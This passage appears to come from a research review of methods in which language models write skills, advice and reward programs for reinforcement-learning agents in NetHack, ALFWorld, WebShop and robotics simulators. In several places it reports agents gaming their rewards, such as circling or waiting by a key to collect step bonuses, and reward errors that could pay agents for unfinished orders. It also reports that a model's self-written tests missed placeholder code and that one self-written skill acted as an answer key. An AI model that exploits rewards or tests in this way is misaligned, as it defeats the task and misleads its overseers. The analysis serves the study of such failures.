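Before the program runs in the game, the model writes a test that simulates NetHack and produces a list of skills and depths. The model then checks whether the list fits the request and, if it doesn't, revises the program, up to three times. This checking helped the 405-billion-parameter model but made no significant difference for smaller ones. Larger code-writing models also produced better agents overall. Generating a program takes about 9,000 tokens (word fragments), which cost under three cents at the cheapest price the team cites.

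### How well the agents did

The team compared MaestroMotif with Motif agents trained separately for each task. The results average three training runs, each with three generated programs:

| Task | MaestroMotif | Motif trained for the task |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Gnomish Mines | 46% | 9% |
| Reach Delphi | 29% | 2% |
| Reach Minetown, deeper in the Mines | 7.2% | 0% |
| Transactions with shopkeepers | 0.66 | 0.08 |
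| Items with price identified | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Items checked for curses | 1.60 | 0.05 |

The first three rows give success rates, and the others give average counts. An agent trained on the task's own reward plus the game score reached the Mines in 3.2% of games and never reached Delphi or Minetown.

Three composite tasks each required reaching several goals in order. MaestroMotif succeeded in 24.8% of games when asked to move between the first three levels, collect 20 gold pieces, defeat 25 monsters and then try to quit the game. It succeeded in 7.1% when it had to gain experience on the first level, sell an item to a shopkeeper and survive another 300 steps, and in 7.9% on the Discovery Hunger task. The other methods that take language instructions (Motif, a reward based on text similarity, and a Llama model choosing actions directly) scored 0% on all three.

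MaestroMotif had received more information than the methods it was compared with, so the team ran a control that gave Motif and the Llama player all of it, including the generated code. Their results hardly changed. Motif still reached the Mines in 9% of games, and the Llama player in 0.3%. The advantage therefore came from dividing the task into separately trained skills, and the extra information helped little without that division.

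However, the tasks favour the method. The same researchers chose the skills and built the benchmark, and the two match closely. The navigation tasks depend on taking stairs, and the interaction tasks depend on shops and altars. The results show that the skills combine well for tasks their designers had in mind, which is easier than handling unanticipated requests.

The Llama player is also now a weak comparison. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, GPT-5 reached the Gnomish Mines in 3% of games using single commands and in 47% using a library of 78 skills written as code. The 47% almost equals MaestroMotif's result, though the two studies used different set-ups. GPT-5 needed no training in the game, but the researchers had to supply code for each skill. MaestroMotif needed a description of each skill and billions of steps of practice.

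The team acknowledges that the agent in any system of this type can do only what its skills allow in combination. For example, prayer is among the actions available to the neural network, but none of the five descriptions calls for it and the Worshipper's discourages it, so a program has no reliable way to make the agent pray. The designer has to foresee such needs before training.

One remedy is to let the program or model choose single actions as well as skills, which Sutton and colleagues' definition already allows. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* removed groups of skills from the library and found that performance generally fell less for agents that could also use single commands than for agents restricted to skills. With the full library, agents that could use both progressed about as far as the skill-only agents but cost $1.36 per game instead of $0.59.

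### Judgements that nobody checks

A person wrote the five descriptions, but models produced most of what the agents learned from, with little checking. The feedback model gave answers in a usable format about 98% of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how often it chose correctly. The final success rates test the labels only indirectly. When an agent fails to reach Minetown in 93% of games, the cause could be bad labels, a bad stop condition, a bad program or the difficulty of the game.

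The team did not put the start and stop functions through the cycle of testing and revision, because it considered them much simpler than the programs. But a small error in them can do lasting damage. If the start function looked for the wrong character, the Merchant would never run during training and would learn nothing, and the program would give no error message.

The same model wrote the programs, wrote their tests and judged the outcomes, and this kind of check can fail. In the published program for the training phase, the functions for detecting shops and altars are placeholders that always return "false", so a test that relies on them never reaches the lines that call the Merchant and the Worshipper. In the published test output, every call to the Descender also succeeds immediately, which a real game doesn't guarantee.

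The program for Discovery Hunger has a more obvious fault. It marks the food as eaten as soon as it calls the Discoverer for the second time in the Mines, without checking that the agent was hungry or ate anything. In a later step, the model writes code to read such variables from the game, which may have fixed this, but the program as printed would send the agent on towards the Oracle even if it had found no food. Klissarov and colleagues concede that self-written tests are not foolproof, and suggest letting the model revise its program after seeing records of real play.

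Zabounidis and colleagues criticise MaestroMotif and related methods for fixing the skills before training, with no way to correct them from results. In their system, SCALAR, a language model proposes the skills, including what each one requires and achieves, then compares these proposals with the first successful attempts and revises them.

Many of the initial proposals were wrong. To collect a diamond, the model planned to gather 19 wood, 11 stone and 3 iron, but 9, 5 and 1 were enough. Without the revisions, the success rate for collecting a diamond fell from 88% to 67%. For growing and eating a plant, it fell from 91% to zero, because the agent has to stay alive for about 600 steps while the plant ripens, and the game's manual doesn't explain how. When the researchers doubled the iron needed for a pickaxe, the agent collected a diamond in 5% of games with the old specification and in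 86% after the model corrected it.

This check misses anything that is useful but not strictly necessary, because the model compares proposals with successful attempts. SCALAR agents skipped fighting above ground because they could enter the dungeon without it. SCALAR's main version entered the dungeon in only 58% of games, compared with 77 to 97% for ordinary agents, which had earned rewards for fighting along the way. The method also needs game states that a program can read as a list of facts, such as how much wood the agent holds.

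### Do human-written descriptions make agents safer?

Klissarov and colleagues argue that people can put important knowledge into the descriptions, which "may enhance safety and performance for the resulting agents" even when the AI models involved are imperfect. Their results support the claim about performance. As evidence for safety, they point to sensible prohibitions in the descriptions, such as not stealing from shops and not angering the god. But the experiments measured success rates and counts of transactions and identified items, which don't show whether the agents obeyed those prohibitions.

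The prohibitions also may not work as written, because the threshold turns low scores into zero, as in Motif. Even if the Merchant's reward model gives theft the lowest score of all, the instruction can stop the agent from earning a reward for theft but can't impose a penalty. An agent might still avoid stealing if it tends to get killed afterwards, since a dead agent earns nothing more, but that deterrent comes from the game and not from the description.

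People also write descriptions with gaps. Motif's combat prompt made no exception for pets, and the Ascender's description even tells the feedback model to disregard consequences. A careful reader could catch that phrase before training, which is probably the better argument for safety. Descriptions and programs are short enough for a person to check by reading, as the fault found in the Discovery Hunger program shows, and the repository includes the labels, code and trained weights. The team could test whether the warnings change behaviour by training the Merchant with and without the sentence about stealing, then counting thefts.

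## Skills written by a language model

People wrote the five descriptions that MaestroMotif's skills are based on. When the agent is a language model, another model can write the skills too, as short pieces of advice that the agent reads before it acts. Much of this research uses two text environments. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the agent types commands to complete tasks such as heating a plate and putting it in a cabinet. In WebShop, a simulated online store, it has to find and buy a product that fits a description. Both environments check the outcome themselves, so the reward comes from ground truth, and the model that writes the skills supplies only advice.

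### From failed attempts to written advice

Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLRL*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, with help from a stronger one, OpenAI's o3. Their loop has five steps:

1. An untrained agent attempts the tasks, and the system keeps the records of both successes and failures.
2. o3 turns the records into skills. From a success it extracts the strategy. From a failure it works out where the attempt went wrong, what the agent should have done, and which general rule would prevent the mistake.
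3. Before each task, the system adds skills to the agent's prompt. It always includes the general ones, along with up to six for that type of task whose text resembles the task description.
4. The agent practises with these skills and learns by reinforcement learning.
5. Every five training steps, the system tests the agent. Where it succeeds less than 40% of the time on a type of task, o3 reads the new failures and writes up to three more skills.

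Each skill has a name, a principle and a condition of use. One of the general skills for ALFWorld reads:

- **Name:** Immediate Acquisition
- **Principle:** "As soon as a required object becomes visible and reachable, take it immediately."
- **When to apply:** when the agent first sees an object that the goal requires

The training algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), has the agent attempt the same task eight times and compares each attempt with the others:

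advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.25. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task. Advice can therefore help most on hard tasks, where it may produce the first success.

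The 7B model initially used written advice poorly. The researchers therefore had o3 write thousands of demonstrations of an agent applying the skills (7,500 for ALFWorld alone) and trained the model to imitate them before starting reinforcement learning.

The finished agent succeeded on 89.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 77.6% for an agent trained by GRPO without skills. The skills may not explain all of this gain, although Xia and colleagues attribute it entirely to them. An agent with skills but without the demonstrations reached only 65.2%, which is worse than the GRPO agent without skills. The benefit of step 5 is clearer, since success fell to 84.4% when o3 wrote no new skills during training.

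The choice of teacher made a large difference. The 7B model reached 42.5% when it replaced o3 as its own teacher. Kimi K2.5, a far larger model, reached 88.5% when it taught itself and 91.4% when o3 taught it. The teacher writes the demonstrations as well as the skills, so these figures don't show how much of the difference is due to better skills.

### One model that selects, uses and writes

*Skill1* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the teacher and starts with an empty library. A single 7B model writes a search query for the task, ranks the five skills that the search returns, attempts the task with the top one in its prompt, and then writes a new skill based on the attempt. The new skill enters the library only if the attempt succeeded.

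In one test, the agent had to heat a plate in a kitchen that had stove burners and a microwave. The burners don't work on plates, but the task description doesn't mention this. The agent retrieved a note from an earlier task where the burners had failed and the microwave had worked. It then went straight to the microwave and finished in six actions.

Training needs a separate reward for each of the three jobs, and Skill1 derives them all from the result of the attempt, r, which is 1 or 0. For using a skill, the reward is r itself. For selection, the system keeps a running score U for each skill, which it updates whenever a search returns that skill:

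new U = 0.95 × old U + 0.05 × r

The agent earns a reward for ranking the five skills in the order of their scores. The reward for writing compares the result with the best score among the five:

writing reward = r − highest U

If the best available skill scores 0.9, a success earns a reward of only 0.1 and a failure earns a reward of −0.9. If the best skill scores 0.3, a success earns 0.7. The agent therefore gets the most reward by writing about successes in situations that the library covered badly.

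However, the formula doesn't depend on the new skill's content, so after the same successful attempt, a sound lesson and a false one would earn the same reward. Shi and colleagues accept this as an approximation, because the skill's effect on later tasks isn't yet known when the agent writes it. A false lesson shows up only later, through a falling score, and the system deletes skills only once the library holds 5,000.

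The agent reached 97.5% on ALFWorld, averaged over three training runs, and 80.9% without the library. When it stored raw records of attempts instead of written lessons, it reached 92.4%. In SkillRL, the same 7B model reached only 42.5% as its own teacher. The two systems differ in many ways, but this suggests that a weak writer can build a useful library if training also improves its writing and the system keeps skills based on their results.

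### Skills that stop helping

Skill1's prompt warns the agent that retrieved lessons may be outdated. SkillRL has no such safeguard and only adds skills. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLFORGE*, took SkillRL's published library and the same 7B model, and added a way to remove and rewrite skills during training. Their system gives each skill a fitness:

fitness = successful attempts with the skill / all attempts with the skill

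An attempt counts if the system put the skill in the agent's prompt, whether or not the agent followed it. Until a skill has five attempts, its fitness is set at 0.5. Every ten training steps, the system reviews the library by these rules:

| Change of status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Trial to active | At least 10 attempts |
| Active to stable | Fitness of 0.7 or more after at least 30 attempts |
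| Stable back to active | Fitness below 0.5 |
| Active to retired | Fitness below 0.4 after at least 20 attempts, or 50 for an original skill |

The system also selects up to five active skills with a fitness between 0.4 and 0.7, favouring the weaker ones, and sends them to Kimi K2.5 with examples of recent failures. Kimi writes a new variant of each, which enters the library on trial while the original stays. Once the library is full, the system removes the active skills with the lowest fitness.

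One original skill, an instruction to take a target object on sight and never leave it behind, closely resembled Immediate Acquisition. Kimi's first variant added a check that the object was in the agent's inventory, and this variant became stable. Another variant required the agent to pick up the target before going to any furniture. This fails when the agent has to find a lamp first, and the system retired the variant at a fitness of 0.24.

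Because fitness covers a skill's whole history, it changes slowly. A skill with 75 successes in 100 attempts has a fitness of 0.75. If the agent then succeeds only once in every five attempts, the skill's fitness takes more than 175 further attempts to fall below 0.4. Ge and colleagues chose this so that a run of hard tasks would not remove a good skill. A faster-moving average lowered success by one percentage point across their three test environments.

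They report that 57.2% of retired skills had once been stable, and call this delayed obsolescence. In their account, advice that helped a weak agent begins to mislead it as it improves. Two annotators examined 318 removals and judged that 74.5% of the skills had imposed too rigid an order of steps, while only 3.1% were simply no longer needed. The annotators agreed only moderately at first and settled their disagreements by discussion.

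The evidence that old skills go stale is weaker than it appears from the 57.2% figure. The published counts imply that 83 of the 84 skills retired in the main runs were Kimi's rewrites, and one came from the original library. When the researchers turned rewriting off, the system rarely retired anything. Most of the retired skills were therefore recent variants that did well at first and then failed. A skill can be rated stable after as few as 30 attempts, so some of these variants may have done well at first only because their early attempts were easy.

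The table compares agents trained from the same 7B model, using results from several papers:

| Method | Who writes the skills | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No skills | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO, another training algorithm | No skills | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| SkillRL | o3 | 89.9% | 72.7% |
| SkillForge | o3, with rewrites by Kimi K2.5 | 92.4% | 78.4% |
| Skill1 | The agent itself | 97.5% | 82.9% |

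GiGPO uses no written skills and still does slightly better than SkillRL, so a better training algorithm can improve results as much as a skill library. On ALFWorld, SkillForge solves about three more of the 130 test tasks than SkillRL. Its lead on WebShop is larger, but Ge and colleagues trained each version only once. They tested each trained agent five times, which measures how much results vary between attempts by the same agent but not between training runs.

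One control does support their method. When they gave SkillRL the same number of Kimi's rewrites but removed nothing, it reached 90.3% on ALFWorld and 74.2% on WebShop, so extra advice alone doesn't explain the lead. When they switched off one part of the method at a time, the largest loss was 3.5 points on WebShop, from skipping a filter applied before training. That filter typically removes no more than three skills. It also discards demonstrations that relied on those skills, which may explain some of the loss, but some may also be chance variation between runs.

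### Several skills, one result

SkillForge puts six skills in the prompt at a time, and all six receive the same 1 or 0 after the attempt. A useless skill that always appears with the same five good ones would have the same fitness as they do. Fitness also measures how often the agent succeeds with a skill, rather than how much the skill helps. A skill that raises success on a hard task from 10% to 35% would have a fitness of 0.35 and could be retired, while one that lowers success on an easy task from 95% to 80% would be rated stable.

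Ge and colleagues tested how much sharing credit among skills matters by estimating what each skill added to the sets in which it appeared, and using that estimate in place of the shared result. The two methods agreed on 269 of 290 retirement decisions, and the 21 disagreements mostly concerned little-used skills near the threshold. Average success was 73.1% with the estimates and 73.2% with the shared result. In a second test, the agent received only one skill per attempt, which made the credit exact. Average success fell to 72.4%, but the agent also had less advice. Sharing the credit seems to have done little harm in these environments.

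Skill1 always gives the agent a single skill, so it could use the result of each attempt to score that skill alone. Instead, it updates the scores of all five skills from the search, including the four that the agent didn't use. Shi and colleagues justify this by treating a skill's appearance in the search results as evidence that it suits that kind of task.

### Do models write useful skills?

These experiments combine written advice with reinforcement learning, so it is hard to judge the advice on its own. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested skills on finished models without training them further. They gave the models 87 realistic work tasks, from analysing flood risk to scheduling a factory, and checked the results with automatic tests. Here, a skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts. The agent sees each skill's name and a short description,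 and decides whether to open it.

The researchers tested three agents, comparing human-curated skills with skills written by each agent's own model. In one session, each model studied the task and wrote skills without solving it. In a second session, it attempted the task with only those skills.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written | Human-curated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
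| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Skills that models wrote for themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, while curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. In an earlier version of the benchmark, self-written skills lowered success by only about 1.3 points.

Poor advice explains only part of the drop. The researchers examined 12 runs by Codex and Gemini CLI and found that in 10 of them the agent never opened its skills. The advice can't have misled the agent in those runs, so the large drop for these two agents remains mostly unexplained. Claude Code wrote its skills and solved the task in the same run, and writing the skills sometimes used up the time. On one task, the model had already produced a correct file while preparing its skill, but the run ended before it could submit an answer.

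Some of the advice was wrong, however. In a task about a 3D scan, the self-written skill stated that the measurements were in millimetres, and the agent's answer was off by a factor of a thousand. The curated skill included a warning against this assumption. The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the case is not clear-cut. In the clearest success for a self-written skill, the model had written the skill inside the test environment and listed the components that needed fixing, so the skill was an answer key rather than reusable advice.

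The comparison also favours the human-curated skills because Li and colleagues chose skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, average success fell on 13 of the 87 tasks when agents had curated skills, often because a skill prescribed one elaborate procedure where a simpler one would have worked. The annotators of SkillForge's retired skills had found much the same fault in skills written by models.

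Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, got a more favourable result on 83 SkillsBench tasks by letting the model test the skills it wrote. An optimising agent runs the task with a draft skill, reads the record to see why an attempt failed, and writes one or two revised versions. It tests these and passes them to a separate reviewer, which rejects any that the working agent never opened. The optimising agent can write up to four versions of each skill. The optimising and working agents both used GPT-6 Luna, so the advice didn't come from a stronger model.

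The resulting skills led to success on 60.7% of tasks, compared with 56.4% for the human-curated ones. The optimising agent's own instructions are also a skill, which it had improved beforehand by practising on other optimisation tasks. Without that practice, the skills it produced led to success on 55.9% of tasks, about the same as the human-curated ones.

These skills differ from the self-written skills in SkillsBench mainly because they were tested. From a few trial runs, a model can learn that its units are wrong or that the agent ignores its description, which it could not discover by writing the skill once. Tao and colleagues also let the optimiser revise the description, which determines whether the agent opens the skill. But their comparison gives the model an advantage, since it could learn from failed tests while the people who wrote the curated skills worked independently of the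 benchmark. The result shows that a model with test results can match people without them. Like SkillsBench, the experiment leaves the working model's weights unchanged, so it provides little evidence about whether such skills would stay useful as reinforcement learning changes the model.

### When a model also judges success

Testing a skill requires a way to tell whether the task succeeded, and most real websites have no program that checks this. *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a vision-language model for the check. Another model uses information about a website to propose tasks that a user might want done there, and the agent attempts them in a browser. The vision-language model then judges from screenshots and the agent's answer whether the agent succeeded, and this yes-or-no judgement is the reward.

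The researchers call the result skill discovery. The proposed task serves as the skill description, and the agent learns the behaviour through training. The system doesn't build a library of advice. Practice on the proposed tasks also improved the agents' performance on tasks written by people.

This removes most of the human work, but it also removes the protection that ALFWorld's built-in check gives SkillRL and Skill1. With that check, bad advice from o3 makes the agent fail more often, and its measured success rate falls. Here, if the evaluator mistakes an unfinished order for a completed purchase, the agent is rewarded for leaving orders unfinished, and its measured success rate rises. The proposer can also suggest tasks that are impossible on the site, and any reward for those tasks must be a mistake.

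## Reward functions written as code

A language model can also write the reward function as a short computer program. The simulator runs the program after every action, so training needs no further calls to the model. *RF-Agent* (2026) gives an example of the prompts these systems use. The example begins "You are a reward engineer", describes the environment's available variables, such as the positions of an object and its goal, and includes an instruction to write a Python function that calculates a numerical reward from them.

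### Eureka: search by training

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, built the best-known system of this kind, using GPT-4. It works in rounds:

1. GPT-4 reads the task description and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the environment's variables, and writes 16 reward programs.
2. The system trains a policy with each program that runs, then scores the policies with a fitness function. This is a ground truth that the designer supplies, such as whether the robot completed the task.
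3. It takes the program with the highest score and records how each component of its reward, and the fitness, changed during training.
4. GPT-4 reads the program and this record, and writes 16 revised versions.

GPT-4 writes 16 programs in each round, and a search lasts five rounds. Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for a total of 400 programs. Sampling many programs at once protects against code that crashes. If half of GPT-4's programs failed to run, all 16 in a round would fail only about once in 65,000 rounds.

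The record of components matters because a fitness score can show that a policy failed but not which part of the reward was at fault. When GPT-4 received only the fitness score, the average score on one of the two sets of tasks fell by 28.6%. Revision also helped, since two rounds of 16 programs did better than 32 first drafts.

One published example is a program for turning an object in a robot hand:

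reward = 0.5 × e^(−30 × rotation error) + 0.3 × e^(−10 × fingertip distance) − 0.2 × speed penalty

An earlier version used 20 in place of 30, had no speed penalty, and added the fingertip distance itself to the reward.

Eureka's rewards outperformed those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robotics tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. But Eureka selected its programs using the same fitness function that scored the comparison, while the human rewards came straight from the benchmarks. The training settings favoured the human rewards, though, because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings for those rewards.

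High fitness doesn't guarantee that people will like the behaviour. Ma and colleagues also taught a simulated humanoid to run using a person's written comments instead of the automatic record. This humanoid ran slightly slower than the one with the highest fitness, but its gait looked safer and more stable, and a large majority of 20 viewers preferred it.

### Text2Reward: correction by a user

*Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) relies mainly on user comments to correct a reward. GPT-4 reads a compact description of the environment, written as Python classes, and produces one reward program. After training, a user watches a video of the agent and types what is wrong, and GPT-4 revises the program.

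In one task, a robot arm had to stack one cube on another and let go. The first reward program gave up to 3 points per step while the arm held the cube in the right place, and 5 once the arm had released it and the cube was still. The robot stacked the cube but kept hold of it, perhaps because letting go reduced its reward by about 2 points per step until the cube came to rest. The researchers, acting as the user, wrote that the robot should release the cube, and later asked for a denser reward. Two rounds of such comments raised success from zero to nearly 100% when GPT-4 had also seen an expert's program for a similar task, but helped less when it had not.

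Without any feedback, the generated rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The researchers judged from videos that six new movements, including a backflip, succeeded in 94 to 100% of attempts.

### When the model also defines success

Eureka needs a fitness function, so someone must already know how to measure success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, had a model write both the reward and that measure. Their system, LEARN-Opt, generates three evaluation programs and selects the best reward by majority vote among them. They ran LEARN-Opt and Eureka ten times on each of five tasks, mostly with a small model, GPT-4.1 nano.

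With both Eureka and LEARN-Opt, the average search produced a worse reward than the simulator's own on every task. For a four-legged robot called Ant, the original reward led to an average forward speed of 7.04. Eureka's rewards averaged 5.55 and LEARN-Opt's 5.30, although the best of the ten searches reached 7.82 and 8.07, respectively. Cardenoso and Caarls picked these best cases by the same test scores that they reported, which somewhat inflates the results. When they gave LEARN-Opt a human-defined measure of speed, its average rose to 7.01, so a ground truth still helped. Other models also produced poor averages and good best cases, so a single successful search is weak evidence that a method is reliable.

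### ROOT: a search that remembers

In October 2026, *ROOT* addressed failures that may not show up in numerical training records. For example, a robot dog told to trot may pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, yet still earn a high reward for forward motion.

ROOT has a video-language model describe how each trained policy moves. It keeps every reward program, policy and description in a tree, where each new program branches from the one it revises. One instance of a language model proposes which program to revise next and how, a second criticises the proposal, and a third settles the plan. If a revision makes the behaviour worse, the search can return to an earlier program.

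The researchers tested seven movements on four simulated robots and measured most of them from foot contacts and other simulator data. For a robot dog's canter, ROOT scored 70.5%, compared with 67.8% for Text2Reward and 0.8% for Eureka. On a sideways crab-crawl, Text2Reward scored 65.2% and ROOT 47.7%. Human viewers compared videos of three of the movements and preferred ROOT's in 51 to 63% of cases, excluding ties. A trotting policy kept its diagonal leg pattern on a real robot.

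Removing the memory of earlier experiments lowered average accuracy on three tasks from 51.2% to 10.7%, and removing the video descriptions as well lowered it to 1.9%. Luck could account for part of these drops, because the error margins cover repeated tests of one selected policy, not repeated searches, and Cardenoso and Caarls's results varied a lot between searches.

### Two common faults

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) notes that in most of these systems, the model receives training results but must infer which incentive caused a failure. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied faults in the reward code directly and tried to help the model correct them. They worked mainly with grid puzzles and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Two faults recurred in the reward programs it wrote.

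The first is reward flooding, in which small rewards at every step add up to more than the reward for finishing. In DoorKey-8×8, a key-and-door puzzle on a grid, one program gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, which earned plenty of reward, and completed the puzzle only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a program gives 0.1 for every step the agent spends near the key. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing there for 200 steps is worth

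0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹⁹) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) / (1 − 0.99) ≈ 8.7

Reaching the goal earns at most 1 and ends the episode, so the agent stops collecting bonuses. The best policy is therefore to stand beside the key until time runs out. In this example, any bonus above about 0.012 per step adds up to more than the goal reward.

The second fault is misreading the environment's interface, the variables and action codes available to the program. In these puzzles, action 0 turns the agent left and action 2 moves it forward, but some programs treated the numbers as directions of travel. Such a program can run without an error message while rewarding the wrong action. Others used information that the environment didn't supply. Xie and colleagues had checked 100 programs written without examples and found that nine made similar mistakes, misusing or inventing an attribute of an object.

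Better documentation seems to prevent most interface errors. When Wang and colleagues described every action and variable in the prompt, none of the programs they evaluated used an invalid action or an undocumented variable. Documentation doesn't prevent flooding, since a program can use every variable correctly and still reward the agent for standing still.

### One-time bonuses and potential-based shaping

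The simplest way to prevent flooding is to give each bonus only once. Wang and colleagues let the reward program record during an episode that the agent has already reached the key. The agent then earns at most 0.1 for reaching the key and nothing more for waiting beside it.

A one-time bonus can still change which behaviour is best. Suppose the door is already open and the agent can reach the goal in 30 steps, for a return of 0.99³⁰, or about 0.740. If it detours past the key, it collects a bonus of 0.1 at step 20 and reaches the goal at step 40. The return is then 0.1 × 0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.751, so the detour is better even though the agent doesn't need the key.

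Potential-based shaping removes this incentive too. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 0.1 near the key and 0 everywhere else, with γ again at 0.99:

- Moving next to the key adds 0.99 × 0.1 − 0 = 0.099.
- Each further step there adds 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.001.
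- Moving away adds 0 − 0.1 = −0.1.

An agent that arrives and leaves on the next step gains 0.099 and then loses 0.1, which discounting reduces to 0.099. The total is zero, even if the agent waits 200 steps before leaving.

The same cancellation happens with any potential. Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, apart from the first and the last. As *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) writes out for an episode of T steps, the discounted total is

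F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(T−1)F_(T−1) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) to the return, which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state. The best policies therefore stay the same, as Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) adds that this guarantee holds however inaccurate the potential is, and even if it changes during training. If a time limit ends the episode and the last state keeps its potential, a small extra term can remain in the return. In the example, an agent still beside the key after 200 steps would gain 0.1 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.013.

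The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how quickly the agent learns it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled to start at −1. Halfway to the goal, a step forward adds at most 0.12. A step into the lava ends the episode, so the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0 and the agent receives 0.5. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal earn the same total shaping reward, so only the task's own reward distinguishes them. But an agent that hasn't yet learned this may favour stepping into the lava.

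*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) proposes letting a language model supply the potential, and acknowledges that a bad potential can slow learning without limit. The guarantee also covers only the task's original reward, so if that reward is wrong, potential-based shaping preserves the error. Eureka's programs replace the task's reward, and Wang and colleagues don't require theirs to take the potential-based form, so the guarantee applies to neither system.

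### Does diagnosing the fault help?

Wang and colleagues used their list of faults to build a repair loop. The agent first trains for 500 episodes with a new reward program. If the average reward is above 0.5 but the agent succeeds less than 20% of the time, the system warns of possible reward hacking. If the average reward and the success rate are both below 0.1, it warns that the bonuses may be too weak. Haiku then revises the program, up to three times, before a full training run of 3,000 episodes.

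In one DoorKey run, the first reward program gave the agent 0.01 for every step it held the key, and the agent succeeded in 29% of practice episodes. Haiku removed that bonus and rewarded progress across the grid instead, which raised success to 67%. Further revisions brought it to 78% in practice and 99% in full training.

The table shows average success over ten runs:

| Puzzle | No shaping | First program | After repair | Human-written reward |
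|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |

The gains are largest in puzzles with clear intermediate steps, such as fetching a key. In LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava, the first program did worse than no reward shaping, and repairing the program recovered only part of the loss. In DoorKey, the researchers trained five programs with five random seeds each, and the choice of program, rather than the seed, accounted for an estimated 96% of the variation in results.

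Longer training doesn't explain the gains in DoorKey and KeyCorridor, because agents without shaping remained far behind when they received as many episodes as the repair loop. To find out whether the warnings helped, Wang and colleagues varied what Haiku received when it revised a program:

| Information given for the revision | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Training results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
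| Results and a general list of common faults | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results, the list and warnings about this program | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list recovered much of the gain. The specific warnings did 10 and 16 points better, but the runs varied so much that these differences could be due to chance.

The comparison between first and repaired programs is also uneven, because the prompt for the first program lacked the list of faults and a full description of the interface. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test on DoorKey and KeyCorridor with Haiku, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Every model received the full interface description and advice on avoiding common faults from the start, and the repair loop began from the same first program it was compared with.

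Repairing the reward programs changed average success by between −5.6 and +15.7 percentage points, but none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In some cases there was little room for improvement, since DeepSeek's first programs already reached 99.5% success on DoorKey. With only ten runs per comparison, the test could also have missed a moderate benefit.

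A simple search was also competitive. Haiku wrote two programs, revised the better one twice using only its training results, and kept the best of the four. This reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for the repair loop with the same number of model calls and episodes. The evidence therefore supports telling the model about common faults before it writes anything, but offers much weaker support for diagnosing each program afterwards.

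### When the warnings are wrong

An agent that earns a high reward but rarely succeeds may be exploiting a flaw, or it may have learned only the first half of the task. In a small test with three runs per setting, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100% when the researchers switched off the reward-hacking warning. They concluded that the warning had caused useful programs to be revised in harmful ways.

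HalfCheetah and Hopper are locomotion tasks that score a simulated robot on how well it runs or hops forward. Neither task defines a point at which the agent succeeds, so the software recorded a success rate of zero, while average reward could reach about 2,000. The system therefore wrongly warned of reward hacking after every practice run, and Haiku responded by removing parts of the reward that worked.

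Wang and colleagues replaced this rule with one that checks whether the score is falling or has stopped rising. The false alarms disappeared, but the agents hardly improved. The HalfCheetah agent scored 2,215 with the new rule and 2,190 with an unrepaired first program. The Hopper agent scored 472 with the new rule, while one that trained on the environment's own reward for 1,600 episodes scored 882, so the extra training helped more than a better reward program did.

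### Code and model judgements compared

The main advantage of a reward program over a reward model trained on preferences is that a person can read it. For example, a reader can find mistakes in two versions of Eureka's program for turning an object. The early version added the distance between the fingertips and the object to the reward, which would encourage the hand to keep its fingers away. The later version corrected this, but its speed penalty is largest just above the permitted speed and almost disappears when the object spins much faster. The program ran without errors, so someone would have to read the code or test the formula to find this problem.

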